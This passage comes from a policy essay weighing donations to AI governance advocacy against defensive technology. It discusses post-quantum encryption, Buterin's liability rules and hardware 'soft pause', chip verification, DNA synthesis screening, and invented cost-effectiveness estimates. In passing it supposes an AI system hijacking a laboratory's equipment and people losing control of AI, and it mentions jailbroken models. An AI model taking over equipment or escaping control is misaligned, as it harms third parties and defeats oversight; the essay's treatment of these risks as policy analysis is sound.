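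For the key sizes people use, Anthropic's method is much slower than existing attacks. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) adds that the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy. Cloudflare carries a large share of the world's web traffic and sells security, so it has an interest in reassuring customers, but independent cryptographers reached the same conclusion.

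Anthropic had shared its findings privately with several cryptographers in November. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that rumours then spread, and that *Nature* speculated on 26 November about a devastating breakthrough. A new panel of outside experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published its assessment alongside the papers. The panel found no practical break and advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards.

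One of its members, Christopher Peikert, said that unstructured lattices now looked more secure, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Another, Daniele Micciancio, pointed out that companies that stopped migrating would be left with RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources.

### What the agencies and companies asked for

On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that American AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies judge that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but want industry and government to upgrade quickly.

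Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) is two sentences long and offers no new evidence of a threat. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also signed it. The eight companies support the government's guidance, urge organisations to adopt NIST's standards as soon as possible, and say they are helping with the change.

The detailed instructions come from a separate NSA advisory for the most sensitive government and military networks and their suppliers. Operators should list every place where they use public-key cryptography and move web connections to TLS 1.3, an up-to-date protocol, with approved settings. They should also isolate and monitor whatever they can't fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. New equipment needs enough memory and processing power for later algorithm changes,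 as Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports. The built-in code that starts a device is especially hard to update, so a bad purchase today may mean replacing the hardware later.

From 1 January 2027, new purchases for these networks must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Reports differ on the deadline for the rest of the government. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that a June executive order moved it from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that agencies have until 2035 to finish, except for the most important systems, which must change by 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures. The accounts would be compatible if Otto meant only those systems.

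The agencies haven't said which discoveries worried them. Matishak and Martin note that the agencies referred to several companies and that the NSA's guidance leaves the lattice standards unchanged, so the warning may concern something other than Anthropic's papers. According to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been briefed on "a big deal" and couldn't give all the details. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, withheld a full verdict until the situation was clearer but told readers to upgrade anyway. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts gave similar advice and saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

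This secrecy is a problem for anyone who, like Buterin, wants defences that people can check. Users can inspect the new algorithms, but they have to trust officials and companies about the reason to hurry. The advice is reasonable either way, because the threat from quantum computers was already a good reason to move to the new standards.

### How far the replacement had spread

Many websites route their traffic through Cloudflare. A visitor's browser sends its request to Cloudflare, which forwards it to the website's own "origin" server if it has no stored copy of the page. Each of these connections needs its own protection. The figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*.

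| Part of the connection | What the upgrade protects against | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keys between browser and Cloudflare | Someone recording traffic to decrypt later | 73 percent of connections that people make from browsers |
| Keys between Cloudflare and the origin server | The same | 18 percent of origin servers can do it |
| Certificates | Someone impersonating the website | Old methods still in use; Cloudflare plans to switch in 2027 |

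If the first two percentages were independent, only about 13 percent of requests that travel both legs would have post-quantum keys on both. The real share could be higher, because the 18 percent counts servers, not traffic, and busy websites may have upgraded first. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* describes the 18 percent figure as the result of a daily scan of customers' servers, so it doesn't cover the rest of the internet.

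The gap between 73 and 18 percent probably has more to do with who has to act than with the technology. Cloudflare turned on the new keys for every website it serves, and recent versions of Chrome, Edge and Firefox support them, so most people got the protection without knowing about it. An origin server, however, changes only when its owner or hosting company updates it.

Quantum-resistant keys had to come before quantum-resistant certificates. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can, and new keys can't protect data that has already been copied. A forged certificate is useful only while someone is connecting, so the new certificates can arrive later, as long as they are in place before a quantum computer can forge the old ones.

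Post-quantum certificates add about 15 kilobytes to each connection, which slows it down. Cloudflare plans to use a more compact design called Merkle Tree Certificates. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for completing the whole post-quantum transition from 2029 to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research.

Cloudflare's keys combine ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method, so an attacker has to break both. This helps if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM with an ordinary computer. It would help much less against a practical version of Anthropic's attack, which needs a quantum computer, because a large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve half too. A second post-quantum method based on different mathematics would be safer, but it would make messages larger.

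Cryptographers had a replacement ready before anyone could carry out the attack it was meant to stop, which is the order d/acc's supporters hope for. But d/acc donors can claim little credit for it. A government agency set the standards, and a few very large companies spread them by changing their default settings. Cloudflare spent almost a decade pushing for the change. The algorithms are public and anyone can run them, so the result is close to what Buterin wants, even though they spread in a fairly centralised way.

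### Crediting a grant with an attack that didn't happen

Donors who fund a defence have to argue about an event that never occurred, while policy donors can point to a law and argue about whether it would have passed without them. Attackers might not have found a repaired flaw, or the maintainers might have found it first. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the maintainers of one program had discovered and patched one of the 18 unplanted flaws in parallel, so the contest added nothing in that case.

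Common attacks are easier to study. Suppose a donor offers a security tool to 500 of 1,000 hospitals, chosen at random, and over the next year criminals break into 25 of those 500 and 50 of the others. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so the donor can reasonably credit the tool. Without random selection, the comparison would be much weaker, because hospitals that volunteer for a new tool are probably already more careful.

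Catastrophes are so rare that a decade without one is only weak evidence that a defence works. If a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year and a defence cuts that to 1 percent, the chance of a disaster-free decade rises from 82 to 90 percent. A disaster-free record would have to last about 295 years to be 20 times as likely with the defence as without it.

The effect of encryption is even harder to measure. Spies don't reveal whether they managed to read a stolen file, so there would be nothing to count even if encryption stopped all of them.

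Donors to defensive technology have an advantage over policy donors because they can test each step short of the catastrophe, for instance by measuring how many planted flaws a system repairs or how many servers use a new algorithm. Researchers can't randomly assign countries to pass a bill and compare the results. But good test results don't show that the grant was necessary, since a company or government might have paid for the same tool a year later. To estimate what the money added, a donor needs to know who else was willing to pay, and grant announcements seldom include that.

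## Where does each approach depend on the other?

Post-quantum encryption spread quickly because a government agency had chosen the standards and a few large companies switched them on. Buterin accepts that other defences will need more than that from governments. With half a century to prepare, people could build every defence he listed in his first essay, but his critics expected superintelligence in about six years and wanted to slow the dangerous technology down as well. Buterin found this the most convincing criticism of the essay. He responded in *d/acc* in January 2025 by describing the AI regulation he would support if the danger were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away.

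### Liability as a way to sell defences

Buterin thinks most regulation is tied too closely to the technology of its day. He rejected the charge that SB 1047, the California bill Newsom vetoed, threatened open-source AI, since it covered only the most powerful models, but he disliked its reliance on the cost of training. The bill's main threshold was $100 million, and within months of the veto the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained an excellent model for about $6 million.

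Liability avoids this problem, because a court looks at the harm and doesn't have to predict which models will cause it. Buterin would place liability first on users, who decide what an AI system does. People who can be sued will prefer tools that follow their instructions closely to systems that act on their own, and he wants companies to build such tools. He also thinks user liability gives companies less reason to keep models closed or to check every customer's identity.

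But some users are poor or anonymous and could never pay for a catastrophe. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company has enough money to be worth suing, so companies would still have to offer products that keep their customers out of court. He concedes that this isn't a complete answer, so he would accept liability for deployers, the firms that run a model as a service, and for developers. He compares developer liability to a tax on control, in which people may build things they don't control, but those who keep control must use part of it for the public's benefit. But a developer could avoid this liability by publishing a dangerous model and giving up control of it.

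His most distinctive proposal, making owners liable when an AI system takes over their equipment, would create customers for defensive technology. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that an AI system hijacks a laboratory's machines and does $500 million of damage to other people. If the laboratory is liable, that risk costs it an average of $500,000 a year, and a $100,000 security upgrade that halves the risk is worth buying. But if the laboratory has only $20 million to lose, the risk costs it an average of $20,000 a year, and the upgrade is no longer worth buying. A law would probably have to require insurance too, so that an insurer with more to lose could insist on the upgrade.

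Donors who pay for secure hardware would gain from a law like Buterin's, which would make the owner of a hijacked machine liable, but they can't create that law by funding engineers. The two bills in Congress on hacking by AI agents would let people sue developers or operators but not those owners, so someone would still have to draft and promote Buterin's version.

### How the soft pause would work

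If liability seemed too weak, Buterin would turn to the soft pause. It would work in four steps:

1. Manufacturers build a trusted chip into all industrial-scale AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, publish digital signatures.
3. The trusted chip checks for all three signatures and lets the hardware run for another week only if it finds them.
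4. To start a pause, one of the bodies withholds its signature.

Because the signatures don't name any device, a signature that works on one company's hardware works on everyone's, and the three bodies can't keep a favoured company running while they stop its rivals. They might try to secretly give the signatures to a favoured company, so Buterin suggests that the chip could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures are on a public blockchain.

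He wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. He would leave laptops and other consumer machines alone because controlling them would require spy chips in people's homes. He claims a year of work in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency. He offers no evidence for that figure, but the pause could be worthwhile even if it were far lower.

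How long the cut in computing power would matter depends on how fast developers learn to use what they have more efficiently. If efficiency triples each year, which is the low estimate, they would make up for a 90 percent cut in about two years and a 99 percent cut in about four. If it grows 60-fold each year, the high estimate, they would make up for a 90 percent cut in less than seven months, though the shortage of computing power would probably slow the efficiency gains too.

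### What could go wrong with it

No customer would choose a chip with an off switch that strangers control, so only governments could get such chips into every data centre. They would have to agree on the design, make the few companies that manufacture advanced chips adopt it, and send inspectors to random sites. Someone also has to negotiate all this years before anyone wants to use the switch. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new industrial chip had the switch, chips without it would still supply an eighth of the total after three years. It would take nearly seven years before the switches could cut AI computing power by 99 percent.

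Requiring all three signatures makes a pause easy to start, including by accident. If each body had a 1 percent chance of failing to sign in any week, through a technical fault or a political quarrel, the chance of at least one unplanned shutdown in a year would be 79 percent. If the weekly chance were one in 10,000, the yearly chance would be under 2 percent. Allowing the hardware to run on two of the three signatures would prevent most accidental shutdowns, but then two bodies would have to agree before a pause could begin.

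Buterin designed the scheme partly to stop armed forces from exempting themselves. A law that closes data centres can easily leave out military ones, but a shared signature applies to both. Yet a government with its own chip factory could make chips without the trusted component. To find those chips, inspectors would have to visit military sites, which governments are least willing to open.

The all-or-nothing rule also means that the three bodies could stop a company from doing something reckless only by stopping everyone, including hospitals that rely on the same kind of hardware. The company might therefore guess that they wouldn't use the switch.

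More than two dozen researchers proposed a different hardware pause in an October 2026 working paper, and two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained it in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For about ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but lack some operations needed for training. Hospitals could keep the AI they already use, so this pause would be much less disruptive than Buterin's. But it would help less in an emergency, because a dangerous existing model could keep running.

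Buterin's view of slowing down has changed. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2026) reports that when Sanders called for a halt to new data centres, Buterin disagreed and said he would rather have the ability to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent. On 8 November 2026, a few days after voters across the country had rejected data centres, he wrote that slowing their growth seemed "quite net good". According to *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026), he argues that better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years what larger ones could do in two, so the delay is short, and that the world needs the time to protect itself against cyber and biological attacks. He also thinks each year of delay to AI would set science back by much less than a year, since AI is only one of the bottlenecks in research.

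By late 2026 the best-known donor to defensive technology was publicly sympathetic to a movement that wants to restrict data centres. But a national moratorium would only pause new construction, and wouldn't give anyone a way to stop the machines already running.

### Agreed triggers and divided models

Buterin has also suggested agreeing in advance on what would trigger a pause. The Israeli news site Srugim reports that he urged Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to use their social media platforms to promote international agreements on AI. Under his compromise, development would continue unless conditions arose such as a global pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment due to automation, or signs that people were losing control of the technology. He wants agreements that the public can verify rather than private deals.

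People who expect AI to go well should find this easy to accept, because they don't expect the conditions to be met. But a pandemic or mass unemployment would come only after much of the harm was done, and a pandemic might have nothing to do with AI. Signs of lost control would come earlier, but governments would disagree about what counts. One government could have treated the July breach of Hugging Face as a clear case, and another as a badly run test. Whoever settled these disagreements would hold much of the power that fixed conditions are supposed to remove.

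His other idea, the "transparent sandbox", would physically divide a model's parameters between jurisdictions, according to EconoTimes. For example, three countries could each hold a third of the model's layers. Each country would do its part of the calculation and pass the result to the next, so any of them could stop the model by switching off its part, and a thief would have to break into all three.

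Distance would make such a model slow. If the three sites were 10,000 kilometres apart, a signal at the speed of light would need about 100 milliseconds to make a circuit of all three. A model that writes one token per circuit could produce at most ten tokens a second in any one answer, though it could work on many answers at once. The slowness might be an advantage in a model that people fear. But governments would have to host and guard the parts under some kind of treaty, and each would need a way to verify that the others weren't secretly assembling a complete copy.

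### The technology that rules need

A treaty between rivals is worth little if each suspects the other of cheating. Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project wants a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check what they are doing. Inspectors would have to find the chips, work out what they were being used for, and avoid leaking the companies' secrets. Location checks help inspectors find the chips, but showing what a chip has computed is harder.

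Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, chips would regularly record a fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's parameters that changes completely if any of them does. The developer would save a copy of the model each time. An inspector could later pick a stretch of the training run, repeat it from the saved copy and check whether the result matched the recorded fingerprint. An inspector who repeated 50 randomly chosen stretches would have about a 92 percent chance of catching a developer who had lied about 5 percent of the run. The inspector could do this on the developer's premises, so the model would never have to leave the building.

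This works only if neither side can tamper with the chips. Neither Chinese nor American officials would have reason to trust fingerprints from the other country's chips if they couldn't examine the design. The open hardware that Buterin funds for users who don't trust manufacturers could solve the same problem for arms inspectors. Inference-only chips would also simplify inspections, because inspectors could check what kind of chip a data centre had without checking every calculation.

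Some proposed rules would need measurements that nobody outside the AI companies can now make. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI suggested in November that companies pace themselves by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and published how its own models had improved. A regulator using this measure would need to know that a company was reporting on its best model, not an older one.

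Governance funders already pay for some of this. Open Philanthropy's grant for zero-knowledge proofs is one example, and Tallinn's priorities include controls built into hardware. FLI worked with Mithril Security, a start-up, on hardware-backed tools for tracing how a developer built a model. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by FLI's president, Max Tegmark, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, proposes that powerful AI run only with machine-checked proofs that it meets safety requirements, on hardware that blocks code without such a proof. This would use formal verification, one of Buterin's favourite technologies, to enforce a control he might well dislike.

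Rules on developers also fail if someone steals the model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that during its six-week postponement, Anthropic has been training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, replacing outside software with its own, and has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The number comes from the company and doesn't show how serious the flaws were. Still, a company that wants strict regulation found a great deal of ordinary security work to do, and without that work, a model approved for one developer could end up in the hands of people no regulator had vetted.

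### Screening orders for DNA

Coefficient's biosecurity grants have supported protective equipment and pathogen detection as well as policy work, and they include some of the clearest cases of governance donors funding defences. DNA synthesis screening is a disputed case. Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens compares the ordered sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. If something looks wrong, an expert reviews the order before the company ships anything. Some laboratories make DNA on their own benchtop machines, and manufacturers can build a similar check into those.

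Supporters regard screening as a defence because it works whether a person or an AI system designed the pathogen, and whether or not someone has jailbroken a model. Buterin groups safeguards in synthesis machines with AI models' refusals and considers both fragile. Both sides have a point. Screening limits who can get a dangerous ingredient, which makes it closer to a chip export licence than to an air filter, which protects people from a virus that already exists.

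There is strong evidence that DNA screening can fail. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of the 38 DNA suppliers they tested had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. This doesn't show that a terrorist would have produced a working virus, since assembling one from fragments takes considerable skill. But screening most needs to stop the customers who have that skill.

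A legal mandate would help because attackers can try many suppliers and need only one that doesn't screen properly. If each of 40 suppliers has a 95 percent chance of screening properly, the chance that at least one doesn't is 87 percent. If a mandate with regular tests raised the figure for each supplier to 99.9 percent, that chance would fall to about 4 percent. A mandate would also protect careful suppliers from losing business to cheaper rivals that skip the checks.

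Zvi reports that the United States had a national policy on screening by late November 2026. Such a policy doesn't necessarily require every supplier to screen. The Biden administration's 2024 framework, for example, applied only to customers spending federal research money, so a private buyer could still go to a company that didn't screen.

Even a strict national law can't stop someone from ordering abroad, modifying an old benchtop machine, or misusing material they had a legitimate scientific reason to order. An attacker might split an order among several companies so that no piece looks suspicious, or use AI to design a sequence that does the same thing as a listed one without resembling it. Companies could catch split orders by pooling their records, but whoever held those records could see what biologists across the field were working on.

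Cryptographers can reduce that danger with methods that compare an order with the list while keeping both secret. The list has to stay at least partly secret because a complete catalogue of dangerous sequences would help an attacker. The public can therefore check the software but not everything it looks for, so this defence can never be as open as Buterin would like.

His objection is a good reason not to rely on screening alone, but screening is still worth including because a filter and a screening rule are likely to fail for different reasons. Screening also costs far less than refitting every building, and a government can start it sooner.

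### What they would still disagree about

A donor from either camp could pay for secure chips, tests of DNA suppliers or research on verification without giving up anything important. The two camps would still disagree about whether a regulator may stop one company and let another continue. Amodei's proposed law would allow a regulator to ban the release of a model that tests showed to be too dangerous. Banning one model would cost much less than stopping the world's data centres, so a regulator is more likely to do it. Buterin wants limits that apply to everyone equally. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, he takes his moral standard from Kant and the Golden Rule, which he uses to argue that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A country that restricts its rivals' chips while exempting its own army does not meet that standard.

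Selective powers can also fail because nobody uses them. Zvi notes that the July version of the FRONTIER Act gave enforcement to an under secretary in the Commerce Department. If that official had no interest in enforcing it, no one else could, including the states. The soft pause partly addresses this because any of three bodies can start it, but Buterin hasn't named them. They would need to be independent enough to defy the US and Chinese governments, yet have enough support from both to get the chips built. Under Plan A, the two governments would control the switch themselves. They seem more likely to accept that arrangement, but it would give every other country less protection.

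The hardest disagreement is over open-weight models. Zvi argues that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model, whatever the government learns about it. If he is right, a governance donor has to accept that some open models might be banned. Buterin sympathises with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere, and finds it hard to take seriously the complaint that they are "distillation attackers", meaning that they train their models on the outputs of American ones.

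Hardware controls could settle this dispute without a vote on open weights. The soft pause would treat open and closed models alike, letting both run normally until a pause began. Inference-only chips could do the same, but Holliday says manufacturers could also set them up to run only approved models. An unapproved open-weight model would then still be legal to download, but data centres built with those chips couldn't run it.

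## Under what assumptions does the next dollar do more in one than in the other?

A donor with $10 million and no loyalty to either camp can compare them by multiplying a few guesses:

governance value = (rise in the chance of a useful law × share of the risk it removes) − (chance of a backlash × harm it does)

defensive value = chance the tool works × share of users who adopt it × share of the risk removed with full adoption

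The numbers in this example are invented, and "risk" means the total chance of an AI catastrophe. Suppose spending $10 million on governance advocacy raises the chance of a useful law by two percentage points, and the law would remove 5 percent of the risk. The spending also has a 1 percent chance of provoking a backlash that would add 5 percent to the risk. On average, advocacy then removes 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 percent of the risk. Suppose the same sum buys a defensive tool that has a 30 percent chance of working, that 10 percent of users would adopt, and that would remove 2 percent of the risk if everyone adopted it. On average, the tool removes 0.3 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.06 percent of the risk, slightly more than advocacy does.

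| Change to the invented numbers | Governance removes | Defence removes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| A backlash is half as likely | 0.075% | 0.06% |
| 15 percent of users adopt the tool | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| Dangerous AI arrives in two years, a quarter of the law's gain comes too late, and 3 percent have the tool | 0.025% | 0.018% |
| The same, but half of the law's gain comes too late | 0% | 0.018% |
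| Dangerous AI arrives in 20 years, the law removes only 3 percent of the risk, and 40 percent have the tool | 0.01% | 0.24% |

Short timelines make both kinds of spending less effective, because users have less time to install defensive technology and laws are slow to take effect. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it doesn't bind developers until January 2027. A backlash can come as soon as the campaign starts, which is why governance falls to zero in the fifth row. Over 20 years, defensive technology has time to spread, while a law based on training compute probably covers less of the danger each year.

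The gap between 0.05 and 0.06 percent is too small to favor either option. If each of the three defensive guesses could be three times too high or too low, the true value for defensive technology could be anywhere from about 0.002 to 1.6 percent. With a three-point chance of backlash, spending the $10 million on governance adds 0.05 percent to the risk instead of reducing it. Some defensive tools can also increase the risk. If a tool that finds software flaws has a 1 percent chance of helping attackers enough to add 3 percent to the risk, its value falls by half.

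### The price of one seat in Congress

Eric Neyman, who writes about political giving, is one of the few people who have published real estimates for these quantities. His *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025) estimates what a donation to Bores's congressional campaign would achieve.

He put the chance that Bores would lose the primary by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6 percent, and the cost of winning one more vote at $300. So $300,000 would raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, or about $190,000 a point. He thought money given on the day the campaign launched was worth 2.5 times as much as money given in 2026, because early strength attracts endorsements. After a 10 percent adjustment for extra spending by the industry's super PAC, he estimated that launch-day donations would cost $85,000 a point.

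He then estimated the benefit of a win. By his estimate, wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would cut existential risk by five percentage points, Congress accounts for a tenth of that, and Bores would make Congress 2 percent better on AI. Neyman doubled the result because Bores might later hold a more powerful office. This gives 5% × 10% × 2% × 2, or one chance in 5,000 of preventing a catastrophe.

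A commenter on Neyman's post converted this to $4 million to $5 million for each basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) of existential risk removed. If the total risk is 20 percent, the invented governance grant removes one basis point for $10 million. The commenter had seen $100 million per basis point given as the upper limit for a good bet. Neyman's figure would stay under that limit if Bores improved Congress by only 0.2 percent, a tenth of Neyman's guess, but not if another of his guesses were also ten times too high.

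In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Michael Dickens (2025), a donor who publishes his reasoning about where to give, rebuilt the election half of the model. He found the structure reasonable but the uncertainty larger, with a middle range of $36,000 to $380,000 a point. Most of that uncertainty comes from not knowing what a vote costs. He also thought 10 percent was too small an allowance for the opposition's response, though he had no evidence for a better number. He was partly reassured by a mistaken belief that super PACs can't advertise for or against particular candidates, so the allowance probably needed to be larger still. His one general criticism was that Neyman had used single numbers instead of ranges. Neyman's "2 percent better" stands in for how representatives affect which laws pass and how those laws reduce risk. Dickens noted that a complete estimate would have to model both, but he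 left that for later and checked only the cost of changing the election result.

In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, six months later, Neyman thought a very close result had become more likely. Bores lost by four points, which is consistent with a forecast that gave him a 20 percent chance. But at Neyman's rate for money given in 2026, the $15 million that Public First spent would have raised his chance of winning by about 80 percentage points, making a win certain. The estimate works for a few extra donations to a campaign, but a donor with $10 million can't use it.

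### Advocacy against research

Dickens also argued more broadly, in a September 2025 report commissioned by the think tank Rethink Priorities, that policy advocacy deserves the next dollar more than technical safety research or policy research does. The summary of the report, *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, estimates that work on getting safety ideas adopted receives less than 10 percent as much money as research. Dickens also cites Jason Green-Lowe's count based on LinkedIn profiles, which found three governance researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe had a stake in the answer because he ran an advocacy group, which has since closed.

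The argument for advocacy depends heavily on how soon transformative AI arrives. Dickens saw a 25 to 75 percent chance of it within five years and thinks research is most useful over decades, so he would rather pay people to brief politicians and draft bills. A legislator who won't write a bill may still sponsor a finished one. Very few people were drafting such bills when he wrote, but by December 2026 Congress had several to choose from, so another draft is probably worth less now.

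Dickens's review of research on protests found that peaceful ones increase public support. He infers that milder forms of advocacy are unlikely to backfire, but says he has no direct evidence for this. The protest research is weak evidence against Buterin's worry about rich donors' campaigns, because such a campaign can look like one man's political machine in a way that a protest march doesn't. Advocacy could also alienate executives at AI companies. If they come to see safety as their opponents' cause, they may devote less computing power to it when it matters most. Dickens admits that people he respects expect advocacy to backfire by default, and that he doesn't understand why.

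Dickens (2025) is open about how much he relies on judgment in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*. He calls campaigning for a pause the "least-bad plan", doesn't expect it to work, and says he has no strong argument for preferring it. He compares advocacy with research but not with secure chips or air filters, so someone could agree with all of it and still think air filters are a better use of the next dollar than either.

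Dickens is more specific about letters to legislators. His *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing the outcome of a vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature, at a median cost of $440,000, and 2.2 million in Congress, at a median cost of $58 million. If the effect were proportional to spending, $10 million would raise the chance of changing a vote in Congress by 17 percentage points, and the governance value in the invented example would rise from 0.05 to 0.8 percent. That would settle the comparison, but Dickens calls all the evidence behind the model weak, and most AI bills never reach a vote that letters could change.

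### What funders publish

Large funders rarely show calculations like these. Coefficient Giving lists cost-effectiveness among its criteria for governance grants, but it uses the term to mean whether the budget is reasonable for the planned work, including the time the project takes from other people. A project could meet that criterion without anyone estimating how much risk it removes. Applicants must also identify the most important ways their project could fail or do harm, which at least makes them consider backlash before the grant is made.

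Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give money away, granted $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work to defend the UK's AI safety institutions. It argued that rebuilding them later would cost far more. This is a good argument if the institutions are in real danger and the work could save them, but not if they would survive anyway or a hostile government would ignore the polls.

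In 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch tried to compare very different projects on one scale. It chose 18 proposals in advocacy, policy, technical research, journalism and training, with funding goals from $50,000 to $2.9 million, and made forecasts for each at three levels of funding. The forecasts in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* all address whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider will take a costly, publicly documented action that relies on the project's new work. For the campaign group ControlAI, a member of parliament signing its statement would count. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, an AI company or a government institute would have to document that it used those tools in an official evaluation.

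Forecasting at several funding levels is an improvement because it separates what the money adds from what would have happened anyway. But the forecasting question measures whether people take up the work, and a politician's signature may reduce risk much less, or much more, than a change in how a company tests its models. A donor would still have to guess the share of risk removed, which is the last term of the formula.

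### Crowded fields and minimum sums

Dickens suggests that the value of another dollar may be inversely proportional to the money a field already receives. If one field receives $20 million a year and an equally important one receives $100 million, the next dollar would do five times as much in the smaller field. Existing funding can lower the value of another dollar for governance by more than that rule implies, because the chance of a backlash may not shrink along with the benefits. In the invented example, if other donors have already funded the best advocates and another $10 million raises a law's chances by one percentage point instead of two, the expected benefit only cancels the expected harm.

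How crowded a field looks depends on how broadly the donor defines it. AI safety as a whole had plenty of money by late 2026, and so did election campaigns about AI, but that is little evidence of whether anyone was paying to draft a liability law for hijacked equipment. A field can also lack funding for a good reason, if other funders looked at it and found nothing that worked.

Hardware often doesn't follow the rule at all. If a first production run of secure chips costs $20 million, a $2 million gift achieves nothing unless others supply the rest, and the gift that completes the sum makes the whole run possible. Small gifts fit advocacy better. Coefficient, the largest funder, prefers to leave projects that need less than $200,000 a year to others, so a donor with $50,000 may find good ones that it passed over because of their size.

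### Mistakes that last

A failed prototype wastes $10 million, but a bad law can stay in force for years. If the backlash in the invented example lasted three times as long and did three times the harm, governance would add 0.05 percent to the risk instead of removing 0.05 percent. Good laws also last, so permanence counts against governance only if bad laws are harder to repeal than good ones.

Dickens isn't very worried that weak regulation will use up the political appetite for stronger regulation, since legislators amend laws all the time. He looked briefly at historical cases and had the impression that weak regulation more often leads to stronger regulation, though he found examples of both. Early environmental laws, for instance, were weak, and later ones strengthened them. His argument is more convincing for a weak disclosure law than for a federal law that bars states from acting,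 because stronger rules usually start in the states.

A donor can also stop a technical project early. Suppose the first $1 million shows for certain whether a tool works, and the donor spends the other $9 million only if it does. With a 30 percent chance of success, the average cost is $3.7 million instead of $10 million, for the same expected benefit. Policy donors can pay in stages too, but a year of meetings with legislators seldom shows so clearly whether the work will succeed.

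### When one grant raises the value of the other

Adding the two formulas together would leave out the effect of any law that makes people adopt a defence. Suppose a liability rule would raise adoption of the tool from 10 to 40 percent. If the rule has a 50 percent chance of passing whatever the donor does, average adoption is 25 percent, and the tool's value rises from 0.06 to 0.15 percent without the donor spending anything on the rule.

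The gain from funding both is much smaller. Raising the rule's chances by two percentage points adds only 0.0036 percent through the tool, because the tool will probably fail and the grant probably won't change whether the rule is adopted. So a donor who thinks such a rule is likely has a good reason to fund the tool now. If the tool already works and nobody is buying it, the money does more in the campaign for the rule.

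### What a particular donor can do

Dickens keeps most of his charitable money in a donor-advised fund, an account reserved for gifts to charity. He can't use it to support political groups, so he ranks them separately and pays for them from other money. Americans also get no tax deduction for gifts to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group. Someone who gives $1 million to a charity can save up to $350,000 in federal tax, which brings the cost of the gift down to $650,000. For a donor who saves the full amount, the lobbying group has to do roughly one and a half times as much good with each dollar to match the charity.

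Candidates can't take large donations. Bores could accept at most $7,000 from each person, and only from American citizens and permanent residents. These donations are public, and Neyman warned people who might want federal jobs that the administration could hold a donation to a Democrat against them. He advised most AI policy researchers who had no recent record of such donations not to bother with small ones. Limits on donations can make modest donors unusually valuable. Someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a well-funded advocacy group, told Dickens that its political action committee depends on them.

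A donor's knowledge matters as much as their legal freedom. If a donor knows enough engineers to pick tools with a 45 percent chance of working instead of 30, the value of defensive technology in the invented example rises to 0.09 percent. If another donor knows which legislators can move a bill, and so raises its chances by three percentage points instead of two, the value of governance advocacy rises to 0.1 percent. Two donors could therefore agree about timelines, backlash and every other general question and still be right to fund different approaches.
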